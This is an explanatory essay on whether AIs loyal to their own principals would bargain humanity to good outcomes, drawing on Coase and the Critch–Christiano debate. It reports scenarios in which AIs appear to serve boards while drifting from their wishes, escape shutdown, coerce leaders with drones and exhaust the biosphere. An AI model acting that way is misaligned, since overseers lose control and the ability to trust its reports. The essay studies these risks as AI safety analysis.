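# Whether AI that faithfully serves each person would let humanity bargain its way to good outcomes

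## What is a loyal AI, and why could many loyal AIs still produce a bad result?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Most of it concerns one AI system and its principal, the person, company or government it acts for. Even if this work succeeded completely and everyone's AI faithfully did what its principal wanted, people would still want conflicting things and face problems that nobody can solve alone, such as pollution and arms races. Some researchers argue that faithful AIs would get humanity through these problems because people could use them to negotiate, make binding agreements and build institutions. Others think such a world could go badly wrong even with every AI working exactly as intended.

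### What "loyal" means

The argument rests on a definition by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he called an AI (A) aligned with its operator (H) when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about research on AI risk, he more specifically called this property intent alignment. In everyday language, an AI with this property can fairly be called loyal.

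The key word is "trying". Christiano compares the AI to a human assistant who buys apples for a boss who prefers oranges. The assistant has made a mistake but is still aligned, because the assistant was trying to get what the boss likes. Better information would make the assistant more useful, but not more aligned. Christiano allows that an aligned AI might make much worse mistakes, such as overlooking a harmful side effect or building an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. So anyone who hopes that loyal AIs will bargain well is assuming that they are skilled as well as loyal.

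Christiano also leaves aside whether the principal's wishes are any good. An aligned AI would try to clarify what its principal wants, and would ask when the question seemed worth the interruption. If the principal still wants something foolish after thinking about it, the AI tries to bring it about. Christiano admits that even "what H wants" is hard to define. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that a person's intention can mean an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome that the person would have endorsed. These can easily differ in a negotiation. For example, a tenant who tells an AI to refuse any rise in rent might happily have accepted a small one in return for a new boiler.

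Christiano's definition covers one AI and one operator, so other people's interests count only if the operator cares about them. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) concludes that an AI that carries out a malicious user's intentions is aligned with that user and dangerous to society. A loyal AI can also harm society when its user is merely self-interested, as the example below shows.

Christiano kept the definition this narrow because he thought a broader one would include problems that were less urgent and would need quite different techniques. The narrow definition also keeps the present question from being trivial. If "aligned" meant "produces good results for everyone", a world of aligned AIs would be good by definition.

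### Two developers and their advisers

In this example, two companies, Ash and Birch, both develop powerful AI. Each must either be careful, which means testing its system at length before release, or be fast. The numbers in the table stand for how good each result is for each company, all things considered, and higher is better.

| | Birch is careful | Birch is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Ash is careful** | Ash 6, Birch 6 | Ash 1, Birch 8 |
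| **Ash is fast** | Ash 8, Birch 1 | Ash 3, Birch 3 |

Ash has an AI adviser, meaning an AI that informs and warns its principal but leaves the action to the principal. The adviser is perfectly loyal and competent, and Ash asks it whether to be fast or careful. If Birch is going to be careful, Ash gets 8 by being fast and 6 by being careful. If Birch is going to be fast, Ash gets 3 by being fast and 1 by being careful. Fast is better by 2 in both cases, so the adviser recommends it without needing to predict what Birch will do. Birch's adviser reasons the same way and also recommends "fast". Each company ends up with 3, when each would have gotten 6 if both had been careful.

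Nobody has deceived anyone or made a mistake. Ash's adviser can explain the outcome exactly in advance, and "fast" is still the right answer to the question Ash asked, because Ash has no control over Birch's choice. A cleverer adviser would give the same answer sooner. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma, the standard case of a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all of them end up with less than they could have agreed on. *AI Alignment* describes the real-world version, in which a developer that would like to be cautious may fear that stopping to evaluate its systems will let a competitor overtake it.

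The trouble comes from what the companies want. If each cared about the other's result as much as its own, it would add the two numbers together and always choose to be careful (12 against 9 if the other is careful, 9 against 6 if the other is fast). Loyal AIs take on their principals' wants unchanged, including where those wants conflict.

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, studied situations in which several principals each hand their decisions to an AI agent. They separate problems of control, where an agent fails to act in line with its principal's preferences, from problems of cooperation, where the agents serve their principals but fail to work well together. They show that cooperation can be very bad even when control is perfect. In some games with two players and two choices each, both agents share their principals' preferences exactly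 and always make the best available reply to each other, yet the only Nash equilibrium (an outcome where neither player can do better by changing its own choice alone) can be arbitrarily worse than the best achievable outcome. This proves that such games exist, but not how often real situations resemble them.

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, think a good deal of it does. They imagine an evening in 2027 when competing AI reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users, the restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking, and hundreds of people can't get dinner in a city full of empty tables. Each system pursues its own objective flawlessly. The paper also cites research on pricing algorithms that learned to charge above competitive prices without explicitly communicating. Großmann makes the general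 point that alignment does not compose, so aligned parts can make up a harmful whole. Both papers argue for a position and illustrate it with cases, and neither measures how a society of loyal AIs would behave. But the table above is enough to support the narrow claim that loyalty alone does not guarantee a good result.

### What an agreement changes

Ash's adviser might suggest calling Birch. Suppose the two companies can sign an agreement to be careful, and each can rely on the other to keep it. Ash now chooses between signing, which brings 6, and not signing, which brings 3. The adviser that recommended "fast" now recommends "sign", and so does Birch's. Their advice changes because the companies have a new option, not because either company has become nicer or either AI more loyal.

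When Ash goes from careful to fast, it gains 2 and Birch loses 5, whatever Birch is doing. Economists call Birch's loss an externality, a loss or gain that falls on someone who had no part in the decision. Since both companies go fast, each gains 2 and loses 5, so each falls from 6 to 3.

The result of 3 each is their disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they don't reach an agreement. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) gives an example with higher stakes, in which two nations consider building one AI system to serve them both. If they can't agree on its policy, they may build separate, competing machines instead, or at worst enter an arms race.

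Going from 3 each to 6 each is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. A change from 3 each to 8 for Ash and 1 for Birch isn't one, because Birch loses. Whether a change is a Pareto improvement depends on where the parties start. If Ash could count on 7 without a deal, agreeing to 6 each would leave Ash worse off.

A mere promise to be careful won't get the companies the 6, since each still gains 2 by breaking its word. They need commitment, a promise that others can rely on because breaking it is impossible or would leave the company worse off. Each company could deposit 3 with an outsider, who would keep the deposit of any company that goes fast. Going fast would then bring 5 instead of 8 against a careful rival, and 0 instead of 3 against a fast one, so being careful would be better by 1 in either case. Any deposit larger than 2 would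 work, provided that the outsider can find out who went fast, which is the problem of verification. In the prisoners' version in *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the dilemma disappears once the two can talk and make binding agreements. Whether AIs could make agreements binding is partly an engineering question. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), which proposed a research field around such problems, lists commitment among the key capabilities for cooperation, along with understanding, communication and institutions. It also warns that the same capabilities can be used for exclusion and coercion.

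The last term is transaction costs, the costs of making and enforcing an agreement. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, the economist Ronald Coase (1960) gave the classic list: finding out whom to deal with, telling them you want to deal, negotiating, drawing up the contract and checking that the other side keeps it. If all this costs Ash and Birch 2 each, they each end up with 4, which is more than the 3 they would get without an agreement, so they sign. If it costs them 4 each, they would end up with only 2, so they don't sign, even though both would have gained from the agreement without these costs.

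### The Coase theorem and the argument built on it

Coase's article led to what economists later named the Coase theorem. Under this theorem, if everyone's rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach an efficient arrangement no matter who holds the rights at the start. An arrangement is efficient if it leaves no further gain for the parties to share.

Coase's example was a London confectioner whose machinery disturbed the doctor next door. A court gave the doctor the right to stop the machines. Coase pointed out that if the machines earned the confectioner more than they cost the doctor, the confectioner could have paid the doctor to put up with them. If the confectioner had won, the doctor could have offered him money to stop the machines. When the two can bargain freely, the machines run if they are worth more than the harm they do, and the court decides only who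 pays whom.

Ash and Birch behave the same way if we treat their numbers as money. If the law allows Ash to be fast, Birch will pay up to 5 for Ash to be careful, and Ash will accept anything over 2, so they can make a deal. If the law lets Birch insist on care, Ash would have to offer more than 5 for permission to be fast, which is worth only 2 to it, so it won't. Ash ends up careful under either law, but it is richer under the first, so the starting rights still matter a great deal to the two companies.

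Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, found dozens of statements of the theorem, many of them inconsistent with one another, and no generally accepted formal proof. Medema's own careful version requires rational parties and zero transaction costs. Coase himself treated costless bargaining as a convenient fiction and spent most of his article on the world where bargaining is costly. This matters for AI because we can't infer from a result about zero costs alone what happens when costs are merely low.

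The argument is that humanity lacks many agreements because it costs too much to find the parties, work out the terms and check that everyone complies. A capable AI could do this work for almost nothing, and its principal could trust it to do so if it were loyal. As the costs fall, the parties can make the missing agreements, whether they are two rival developers or millions of strangers who could never all meet. On this view, if each AI serves its own principal, the principals can bargain their way to good outcomes without anyone having to give AIs a complete theory of the good or settle beforehand what the future should look like.

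Alignment researchers debated a version of this idea in 2021, and it has since gained supporters in policy and economics. Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, gives an especially optimistic account in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, where everyone has a personal AI "advocate". For example, the advocate of a family with an asthmatic child quotes a price for diesel fumes in their street, and a delivery truck's AI works out whether to pay it or take another road. Such an advocate is an AI delegate, meaning an AI that negotiates, contracts or votes for its principal, so it does more than the advisers of Ash and Birch. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, also describes AI agents as people's "faithful representatives" and argues that AI is already collapsing transaction costs. In the chapter *The Coasean Singularity?*,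 economists expect AI agents to reduce those costs dramatically, though they are writing about digital markets, not the fate of humanity.

### Where it could fail

All of these supporters can accept the table, which shows that loyal AIs may do badly without agreements, and still claim that loyal AIs would lead to those agreements. The doubts are about this second claim.

One doubt is that the bargains may be unfair, because people's circumstances affect what deals they will accept. Krier himself gives the example of a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because he needs the cash now. An AI that represents the farmer faithfully may get him a somewhat better price, but he will still need the cash.

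Bargaining can also take too long. If Ash and Birch need two years to set up inspections they can both trust, but their race lasts only one year, the agreement comes too late. Trivedi and colleagues note that AI developers can make changes in days that would take an organisation months, while legislation and social norms can take years to shift.

People may also refuse a deal that would benefit them. Birch's AI can show its board that 6 is more than 3, but the board may still refuse because it doesn't want a rival's inspectors in the building. A delegate's mandate is the range of agreements its principal has authorised it to accept, and a loyal delegate won't accept a deal outside that range, however good the deal is.

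Finally, an agreement can be good for everyone who signed it and still be bad. If two sellers agree to raise their prices, the deal is a Pareto improvement for the two of them, but their customers pay more. The table likewise leaves out the public, which has to live with Ash and Birch's products. Even a deal that includes everyone affected will only be as wise as the wishes behind it, and Christiano's definition doesn't require those wishes to be wise.

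## Where did the argument come from, and what was it answering?

The idea that loyal AIs could solve humanity's problems by bargaining on people's behalf began as a reply to a critic of alignment research. In 2020 and 2021 Andrew Critch, a mathematician at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, argued that making one AI loyal to one user would leave the problem of many users with many AIs unsolved. Several researchers answered that loyal AIs could work on that problem too.

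Critch made his case in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES), a research agenda he published with David Krueger in 2020. Among other dangers, it describes a slippery slope from automation that takes people's jobs to automation that drives them extinct. In November 2020 Critch followed it with a post, *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, in which he promoted research on groups of AIs and on fair collective decisions. He rated some standard alignment topics low. For example, he considered preference learning, which studies how an AI can work out what people want, "not particularly helpful" for keeping humanity alive.

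The November post didn't describe how humanity might die out. Critch (2021) described several scenarios the following March in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, and the debate took place mostly in the comments on that post.

### The Production Web

The main scenario begins with an algorithm that lets software understand language and make plans. Competing companies use it to build "management assistants", which study a firm's cash flow and communications and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find they can let the software run their staff directly and even settle conflicts between them. Firms that hold back start to lose business, so firms in nearly every industry automate, and some replace their chief executives.

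Automated firms make deals faster than other firms, and they increasingly deal with each other. Firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities join with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, until the group, called the Production Web, needs no outside suppliers. One member then develops an engineering assistant that can improve the management software. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced all the human workers at most of these firms, and the workers leave with very generous retirement packages.

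Goods become very cheap, which makes the firms hard to challenge under antitrust law, because courts look at whether consumers are worse off. The firms also find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so auditors have little to follow. Even the boards can no longer tell whether their companies are serving humanity or just appeasing it. By the time everyone is sure something has gone wrong, people depend on the firms for their basic needs and the factories are too well defended to shut down. Production continues and gradually uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans can't survive.

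Critch then retells the story with some steps changed. In one version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, the banks automate as well and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom, and the stricter ones either relax their rules or fall behind. Every version ends the same way. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to continue no matter who carries out which step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Sometimes it is easier to talk the whole group out of the restaurant than to keep one person away. Likewise, Critch thinks aligning or shutting down one company's AI wouldn't stop the Production Web, but reducing the pressure to compete might. He considers both kinds of intervention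 valuable.

A faster version is more relevant here because it is about bargaining software. A company releases free software for automated negotiation, and developers use it to build self-running organisations. Within 150 days, these organisations have deals with almost every major company. They later give away houses and broker a treaty that rids the world of nuclear weapons, using armed drones to pressure some of the leaders into complying. When three of the organisations start covering the Earth with factories, they avoid a conflict by agreeing to divide the planet into three sectors. Humanity dies out even though these AIs are superb negotiators, because none of them is negotiating on humanity's behalf.

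Critch offers these as stories, with no model behind them. One reviewer, who admired the post enough to assign it to everyone he mentored, was unconvinced by its assumption that a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. He objected that real companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can push back, which would slow the process and might stop it in places.

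### Were these AIs loyal?

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of alignment, and Paul Christiano both replied that the AIs in the story were simply disloyal. There was some support for this in the text, since Critch wrote that the firms' "true objectives" were opaque networks of parameters that early training had tuned for productive business practices. Christiano asked why a company that was loyal to its shareholders would try to maximise production at all. Competition might force it to produce and invest as much as its rivals, but wouldn't determine how it used the proceeds. And if food and oxygen were running out, a loyal AI would put as much effort into securing them as the AIs in the story put into new factories. He also asked why a loyal chief executive wouldn't just explain to the board what was happening.

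Critch answered with a more detailed version in which the AIs are much more loyal. At first the automated chief executive meets regularly with its board, whose comments keep it in line with what the board wants. But the meetings are slow and the company is losing ground to rivals, so the board tells the AI to act more and more without these meetings. The AI may warn that its decisions will drift further from the board's wishes, but the board answers, "Do it anyway; done is better than perfect." All the boards wish the others would stop, but no one manages to arrange an agreement, and Critch cites antitrust law as one obstacle.

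The boards are in the same position as Ash and Birch. Dropping the check-ins is the fast option, and the AI points out the downside but doesn't otherwise recommend against it. Critch described the result as a bargaining failure and said he should have used that phrase more often in the original post.

Christiano wasn't persuaded that such an AI was loyal. He considered it a standard example of misalignment when an AI keeps the board happy from one decision to the next but moves ever further from what the board really wants, or when it behaves well only if someone can check. He added that the AIs in the story could do something much better for their principals, know this, and don't care.

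Part of the disagreement is about how to use the word "aligned". Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and thinks it is dangerous to round "almost perfectly aligned" up to "aligned". He points out that 0.9999 is close to 1, but multiplied by itself a million times it is practically zero. Small departures from what people want could compound in the same way over a very large number of decisions. Christiano is happy to talk about degrees, but he thinks the AIs in this story are poorly aligned.

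I think the check-in story should be split in two. In the early part, a board can order a loyal AI to move faster than the board can follow, and the AI can obey after an honest warning. Christiano's definition of alignment allows this, and the board does lose some control. In the later part, the AI helps use up the oxygen, which is harder to reconcile with loyalty. An AI that is still trying to do what its board wants would know without asking that the board wants to keep breathing, so it would help only if it were disloyal or badly mistaken about the effects of its actions.

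One commenter suggested that Critch and Christiano were picturing different kinds of check-in. If a small team can correct the AI in a couple of days, the AI was only slightly off to begin with, and Critch's description fits. Christiano's fits better if the correction takes a large part of the effort that went into training the AI, because it was then badly misaligned. A board also loses very little competitively by keeping check-ins that are quick and take little effort.

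Another commenter raised a problem about who the principal is. Companies usually try to raise their share price, which doesn't always benefit their shareholders. A shareholder might live next to the company's polluting factory, or own shares in a competitor that the company destroys. An AI could therefore serve a company's stated goal perfectly and leave the company's shareholders worse off. This problem already exists without AI, and Christiano's answer about loyalty to shareholders applies only if companies instruct their AIs to serve shareholders' overall interests.

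### What it costs to keep human values

Critch worried that people who use their AIs only to gain more power would win out over people who use theirs to live well. He thought that people who plan only to acquire more resources tend to outcompete those who want other things, such as good relationships with their children. Christiano thought this effect was real but far too weak to matter. His example was a person who saves 95% of their income in an economy where the average is 99%. By the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, he wrote, this person's share of it would have fallen "by about half".

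The fall is actually smaller if wealth grows in proportion to the rate of saving. While the economy grows 10,000-fold, the person's own wealth grows by 10,000 to the power of 0.95/0.99, or about 6,900-fold. Their share therefore drops to about 0.69 of what it was, a loss of less than a third. To lose half, they would have to wait until the economy had grown about 28 million-fold. The correction helps Christiano's case, but the same formula gives much worse results for people who save less:

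| Saving rate, when the average is 99% | Growth in own wealth | Share of the economy, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | about 6,900-fold | 69% |
| 75% | about 1,070-fold | 11% |
| 50% | about 105-fold | 1% |
| 25% | about 10-fold | 0.1% |

Christiano put the current global saving rate at about 25%, so people who kept saving at that rate would end up in the bottom row, ten times richer than before but with almost no influence. He would reply that they could save more. In an economy growing this fast, a small fraction of their initial wealth would pay for a rapidly rising quality of life, and they could invest the rest. He also noted that taxes typically move far more from high savers to low savers than this effect does.

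The formula covers saving, but the boards in Critch's story lose ground because check-ins slow them down. If oversight cut a company's growth rate by 4%, the result would be close to the top row. If it halved the growth rate, the company's share would fall to 1% over the same period. So Christiano's optimism depends on oversight slowing growth only slightly, which he expects if the AIs are loyal enough to need little of it. He said the losses looked tiny "unless single-single alignment turns out to be hard", meaning the alignment of one AI with one person. The calculation also assumes that everyone keeps what they own. Christiano thought that war and insecure property rights were the more obvious ways for competition to do harm, and that the debate should be about the treaties that people, or loyal machines acting for them, would try to arrange.

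Critch agreed that supporting humans would take few resources in the long run, but he worried about an early period in which a small advantage could decide who ends up in charge. He imagined two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. Within A, a subculture develops that cares more about efficient business and has AIs loyal to it. The subculture makes A more productive, A begins to threaten B, and B allows a similar subculture to develop in order to keep up. Each change is too small to make the leaders of A and B call a meeting. Eventually both sides are run by people who don't much care whether humanity survives.

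Christiano asked why the subculture would outcompete people who valued human flourishing and still invested for the future. Critch replied that others would copy it or invest in it. Christiano then asked why it had been worth copying.

Critch's other answer was that the parts of each company that deal with other companies become good at agreeing on simple objectives, such as production, but fail to agree on complicated ones, such as protecting human values. On his account, the parts that handle production therefore cooperate more and more smoothly, and together they overwhelm the people who set them up. At each step, each of these parts is doing what its own side wants, given what the other side is doing.

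This point has some merit, since two firms can count deliveries much more easily than they can check whether a rival has respected human values. But Christiano asked for a concrete case and didn't get a convincing one. In his example of American and Chinese widget makers, an American firm that freely shared its methods with Chinese firms would do worse than one that sold them, so competition would weed out the firm that shared. A firm loyal to its American owners would also sell its methods. Critch answered that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less when both would gain. That is plausible, but it is an ordinary profitable deal, and it doesn't explain why the owners would lose control of the profits.

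### Letting the AIs arrange the agreement

Kosoy took Critch's worry more seriously than her first comment suggested. In her restatement, making an AI loyal makes it somewhat less capable, so companies under pressure will give up loyalty to stay competitive. If the AIs can cooperate, they can agree that nobody will do this, so technical research on cooperative AI would prevent the catastrophe. She objected that people wouldn't have to do the research themselves. Once they had loyal AIs, even ones with no special talent for cooperation, they could ask those AIs to design cooperative successors.

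Kosoy added that uncooperative AIs would have a reason to become cooperative if they saw even a small chance that others would do the same. In the example of Ash and Birch, suppose Ash switches to an AI that is careful only when it can see that Birch's AI follows the same rule. If Birch's AI does, Ash gets 6 instead of 3. If it doesn't, Ash's AI goes fast and Ash still gets 3. But Birch might fake the rule, and Ash would then be careful alone and get 1 instead of 3. On average, Ash gains from switching only if three times the chance that Birch is sincere is greater than twice the chance of being fooled. A small chance of cooperation is therefore enough when AIs can reliably inspect each other, but it may not be otherwise.

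Kosoy called it plausible that cooperation could be reduced to the problem of aligning each AI with its own user, and she wanted more research on the question. The argument is harder to make for the period before every AI is loyal because, as she pointed out, loyal AIs might have to compete with disloyal ones already in use. They would then have to be at least as capable as the disloyal ones. She suspected that they could not fully meet this condition, in which case they would need a significant head start.

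Another commenter applied the same idea to Critch's story, asking why one of the automated chief executives, or more likely many of them independently, wouldn't tell its board where the race was heading and propose a way to stop it. That AI could then approach the other companies, whose AIs would be working on similar proposals. The commenter thought that if researchers could make each AI loyal to its own principal, they would be "in a pretty good place" to leave the remaining problems to the AIs.

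Later supporters developed this claim, and Critch's story only partly answers it. His boards no longer meet their AIs often enough to have such a conversation, but an AI would need only one meeting to propose an agreement, and it could ask for that meeting before the check-ins ended. The better answer is that a proposed agreement may not be reached. Critch said that his automated executives were "not automatically successful at bargaining", however well aligned they were, and Christiano replied that he definitely agreed. Christiano expected loyal AIs to face much the same coordination problems that people do, and never held that loyalty alone produces agreements.

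Another commenter tried to construct a case in which nearly loyal AIs bargain badly. In it, two AIs give 90% of their weight to human values and 10% to controlling resources, and training has taught them to settle into Nash equilibria. If the only equilibrium between them is ruthless competition, they could make the Earth uninhabitable. But the commenter doubted that advanced AIs would work this way. An AI that plans by asking what its users would approve of wouldn't play the ruthless strategy, and its ability to bargain should improve along with its other abilities. Capable AIs might still fail to reach a deal, because even skilled negotiators can fail when each side is unsure how far the other will go.

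Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written widely on the risks of advanced AI, argued that the agreement might not need many parties. In 2021 the United States and its main allies had a combined GDP of more than $40 trillion and China had more than $14 trillion, and AI and computing were even more concentrated. These powers already regulate companies, and have invaded small countries, for reasons much less serious than human extinction. They have also avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons. If each government had an AI adviser loyal enough not to lie about a coming catastrophe, its leaders would learn that they themselves were going to die. A handful of governments could then force a slowdown, and they could accept large losses from it and still stay ahead of everyone smaller.

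On this view the boards don't have to agree among themselves, because governments can impose an agreement on them. Shulman thought the leaders' motive would be more like the fear of nuclear war than the wish to sacrifice for the climate. He said this could fail if AI let tiny companies or countries match the great powers before those powers could block them, because there would then be too many parties to bargain with. He also conceded that, even with loyal advisers, the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, though he thought they probably wouldn't.

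Critch was less confident. He put at least a 10% chance on a race to the bottom this century in which two or more cultures gradually give up control of their technology until humanity dies out against its will. He gave at most about 3% to a single actor taking over the world. Both numbers were personal estimates, and he said they had fallen considerably over the previous three years as computer scientists talked more openly about bad outcomes and governments pressed for regulation. They are compatible with much of what Shulman said, because a 10% risk of extinction, though terrible, leaves room for governments to succeed most of the time.

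The story of the two cultures challenges Shulman more directly, because its changes are too gradual to alarm any leader. A loyal and competent adviser should be able to add up the small changes and warn about the total. But Shulman's nuclear comparison doesn't settle whether leaders would act on a warning about a slow decline with no single moment of danger.

Another commenter described a faster disaster, based on Critch's scenario of a "flash war", in which automated systems turn a false alarm into total war. In the commenter's version, two governments hand military decisions to AIs that are loyal but much worse at this work than anyone realises. The AIs commit themselves to instant retaliation and honestly assure their governments that this is safe. Something triggers one of the commitments, and the war moves too fast for anyone to stop. Shulman found it implausible that leaders would irreversibly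 hand over so much power to systems so bad at forecasting the danger. The commenter replied that leaders might see an AI do well at many other tasks and assume it was good at this one too. The argument therefore also depends on people being able to tell whether their AIs are competent.

### Whether loyalty is enough, and whether to work on it first

The participants were often also arguing about research priorities. One claim in the thread is that if every AI were loyal to its principal, people could deal with the remaining problems. Another is that researchers who want to prevent extinction should work on loyalty first. Someone can accept either claim and reject the other. They might think loyalty would be enough, but work on something else because they expect companies to make their AIs loyal anyway. Or they might doubt that loyalty would be enough and still work on it first, because they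 think nothing else would help without it.

Critch argued for working on cooperation mostly because it was neglected. Trillion-dollar companies want AIs that do what they are told, so they will pay for alignment research. Hardly anyone who worried about extinction was studying ways for many people to share control of many AIs. So he thought an additional researcher would do more good there, though he didn't want existing alignment researchers to change fields.

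Christiano replied that companies weren't yet putting much work into alignment, so a few people could make a large difference. Research fields are hard to expand quickly, and fast progress in AI might leave no time to do it later. He was also sceptical of the work Critch recommended, and thought that improving how existing people and institutions coordinate was generally more valuable than studying groups of learning AIs. Shulman thought that loyal AIs could do that kind of research once they were smart enough, and that the more important coordination problems would come earlier, among the people developing the AIs.

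Even if Critch is right that cooperation research is neglected and Christiano is right that alignment research is urgent, that doesn't settle whether loyal AIs would cooperate, or whether loyalty is enough. Shulman came closest to a direct answer when he said that reasonably good alignment of each AI with its user seemed to remove "a supermajority of the risk". This is a weaker claim than saying that such alignment removes all the risk.

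The disagreement about priorities became milder as the discussion went on. In April 2021 Christiano published his own failure story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, and said that Critch's was similar in many ways. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, observed that Critch had presented his story as a failure of coordination and Christiano had presented his as a failure of alignment, but that both stories depended on both failures and fixing either one would make them much less plausible. Critch agreed. He also welcomed Shah's view that people should mostly choose whichever topic interested them more, and said he had only wanted to show that alignment wasn't "the only game in town".

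They still expected different things from the companies. Critch thought a company would release an AI once it was reliable enough to protect the company's competitive position, without waiting until it was reliable enough for a world in which everyone cooperates. On this view, companies will build roughly the loyal AIs that the argument assumes, and the race to the bottom will start once they do. Christiano wasn't sure companies would build AIs that loyal, because many customers will be satisfied with an AI that seems to do a good job, pleases the board and passes its audits, even if it isn't loyal at all.

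## What forms does the argument take now, and what does each assume?

The people who defended loyal AIs in 2021 mostly left the details to the AIs. Kosoy thought loyal AIs could design more cooperative successors, and Shulman thought honest AI advisers could frighten governments into acting. In an even less detailed version that is still common, humanity either fails to align AI and loses power permanently, or succeeds and then uses AI to solve all its other problems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes this view and argues against it.

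Other accounts give more detail about what happens after alignment succeeds. Some rely on easy bargaining over everyday nuisances, others on AIs that protect the power each person already has, and others on gains so large that nobody has much reason to fight over them. Because their assumptions differ, an objection to one may not apply to the others.

### A price on diesel fumes

Krier starts from a 1986 result by the economists Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz, who showed that externalities are the norm when information is imperfect and markets are incomplete. Governments usually respond with general rules. Krier agrees with the economist Friedrich Hayek that officials can't know enough about people's circumstances to write good ones. A ban on diesel trucks, for example, treats an essential trip and a frivolous one alike. Krier would rather let the people affected make a deal, and he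 thinks transaction costs are the main obstacle.

In his main example, a delivery truck's AI must choose between paying the family with the asthmatic child for the diesel fumes and taking a detour. Suppose the detour would cost the delivery company $2. If the family and their neighbours ask for $3, the truck takes the detour. If they ask for $1, which they consider enough to make up for the fumes, the company pays and the truck drives through. Without AI, finding the residents and agreeing on a price would cost far more than $2, so the truck drives through and the company pays nothing. If a neighbour goes into labour and needs the fastest route to hospital, everyone's AI charges her nothing, or even pays her.

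Enforcement is easy in this case because anyone can see a truck enter a street. Krier admits that some contracts might cost more to enforce than they are worth, and suggests reputation systems and automatic escrow (an account that holds the money until the parties have met their terms). Checking whether an AI developer has tested a system properly is much harder, so we can't infer much about Ash and Birch from the truck example.

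Krier proposes markets for matters such as delivery routes and equal votes for community values such as the character of a neighbourhood. But in one of his examples, a developer who wants to put up an ugly building buys the consent of the homeowners, who pool their demands in a bargaining club. That puts a price on the character of the neighbourhood, which he had listed as a matter for equal votes. People could disagree as strongly about which method to use as about the building, and their AIs would need some way to settle that first.

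One reader of the essay objected that some transaction costs are useful. When a job application takes effort, the employer can infer that the applicant is serious. AI lets people send hundreds of tailored applications, so employers learn less from each one. The reader thought AI interviewers might solve this, but expected an arms race with no obvious winner. The same loss of information could occur on Krier's street if thousands of AIs can register a strong dislike of noise without any effort from the people they represent.

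Krier himself sets two limits. First, the state must enforce contracts. If the delivery company refuses to pay the fee, the residents need a court that can make it pay. Second, nobody can put a price on a catastrophic risk. Someone who intends to release a deadly pathogen isn't looking for a deal, so the state has to prevent the attack. Krier also wants the state to forbid AIs from taking part in anything that creates such risks. He expects AI bargaining to make the state leaner but not to replace it.

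These limits exclude much of what worried Critch and Shulman. Ash can bargain over Birch's haste if it only annoys Ash's customers, but Krier would leave it to the state if it could kill millions of people. But states are also racing each other, and there is no court above them. Krier raises a related problem, credited to the economist Daron Acemoglu, that a ruler can't make a binding promise not to abuse power later because nobody outside can enforce it. He answers that public prices and automated audits would make abuses more visible and more damaging to the ruler. This might restrain a government that fears its voters, but it would have less effect on two governments that fear each other. Krier expects people to start with office thermostats and parking disputes, move on to city planning, and "perhaps one day" use the same methods between states.

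Krier also limits the AIs' loyalty to their users. A personal advocate would obey the law first, then its provider's terms, and only then its user. He expects competition between providers to keep advocates close to what their users want, because dissatisfied users could switch. That is reasonable if switching is easy, but an advocate that has spent ten years learning someone's preferences may be hard to replace.

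### Keeping the power people already have

The next account responds to a fear called gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence as AI replaces people in work, culture and government, without any sudden takeover. In a 2025 paper on this danger, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments have served people reasonably well because they depended on people's participation, and that this incentive to serve them disappears once AI can do everything more cheaply.

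Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, writes in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025) that this problem would be "mostly resolved if people had aligned AI representatives" to help them use the power they currently have. The "intelligence curse" is the related worry that most people will lose power once their labour has no value.

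He relies on an idea called strategy stealing. If a rich investor's AI finds a good way to make money, an equally capable AI can do the same for someone with less. Suppose a woman has savings of $50,000 and the economy grows tenfold. If her AI invests as well as everyone else's, she ends up with $500,000 and the same fraction of the world's wealth as before. Christiano's calculation about people who save 95% of their income uses the same reasoning and has the same weakness, since she has to reinvest nearly everything she earns. Her AI would also warn her if shareholders were about to lose control of a company she part-owned, or if voters were about to lose control of her government. If she seemed to be making a mistake by her own standards, it would tell her, unless she had asked it not to.

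None of this requires her to bargain with anyone. In the discussion of Kulveit's paper, Greenblatt said this could work reasonably well even without coordination, though he allowed that problems which need coordination might be different. Ash and Birch face such a problem. Each company has half of the total whether both are fast and get 3 each or both are careful and get 6 each, so an AI that protects Ash's share has done its job even if the race destroys half of what the two could have had. Greenblatt thinks AI-enabled contracts and coordination would be good, but hard to advance now. He would leave research on how to keep a whole civilisation on course to the representatives themselves, much as Kosoy would.

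Greenblatt's first proposal is that AI companies should have to let outsiders modify their models, so that many firms could compete to offer versions more loyal to their users. The outsiders would need to be able to retrain the models, not just give them written instructions. Inspectors would check that the companies were giving real access, or secure third parties would hold copies of the models and provide the access. He compares this to rules that separate telephone networks from the services that use them. He would still want a safeguard against people using the models to make biological weapons.

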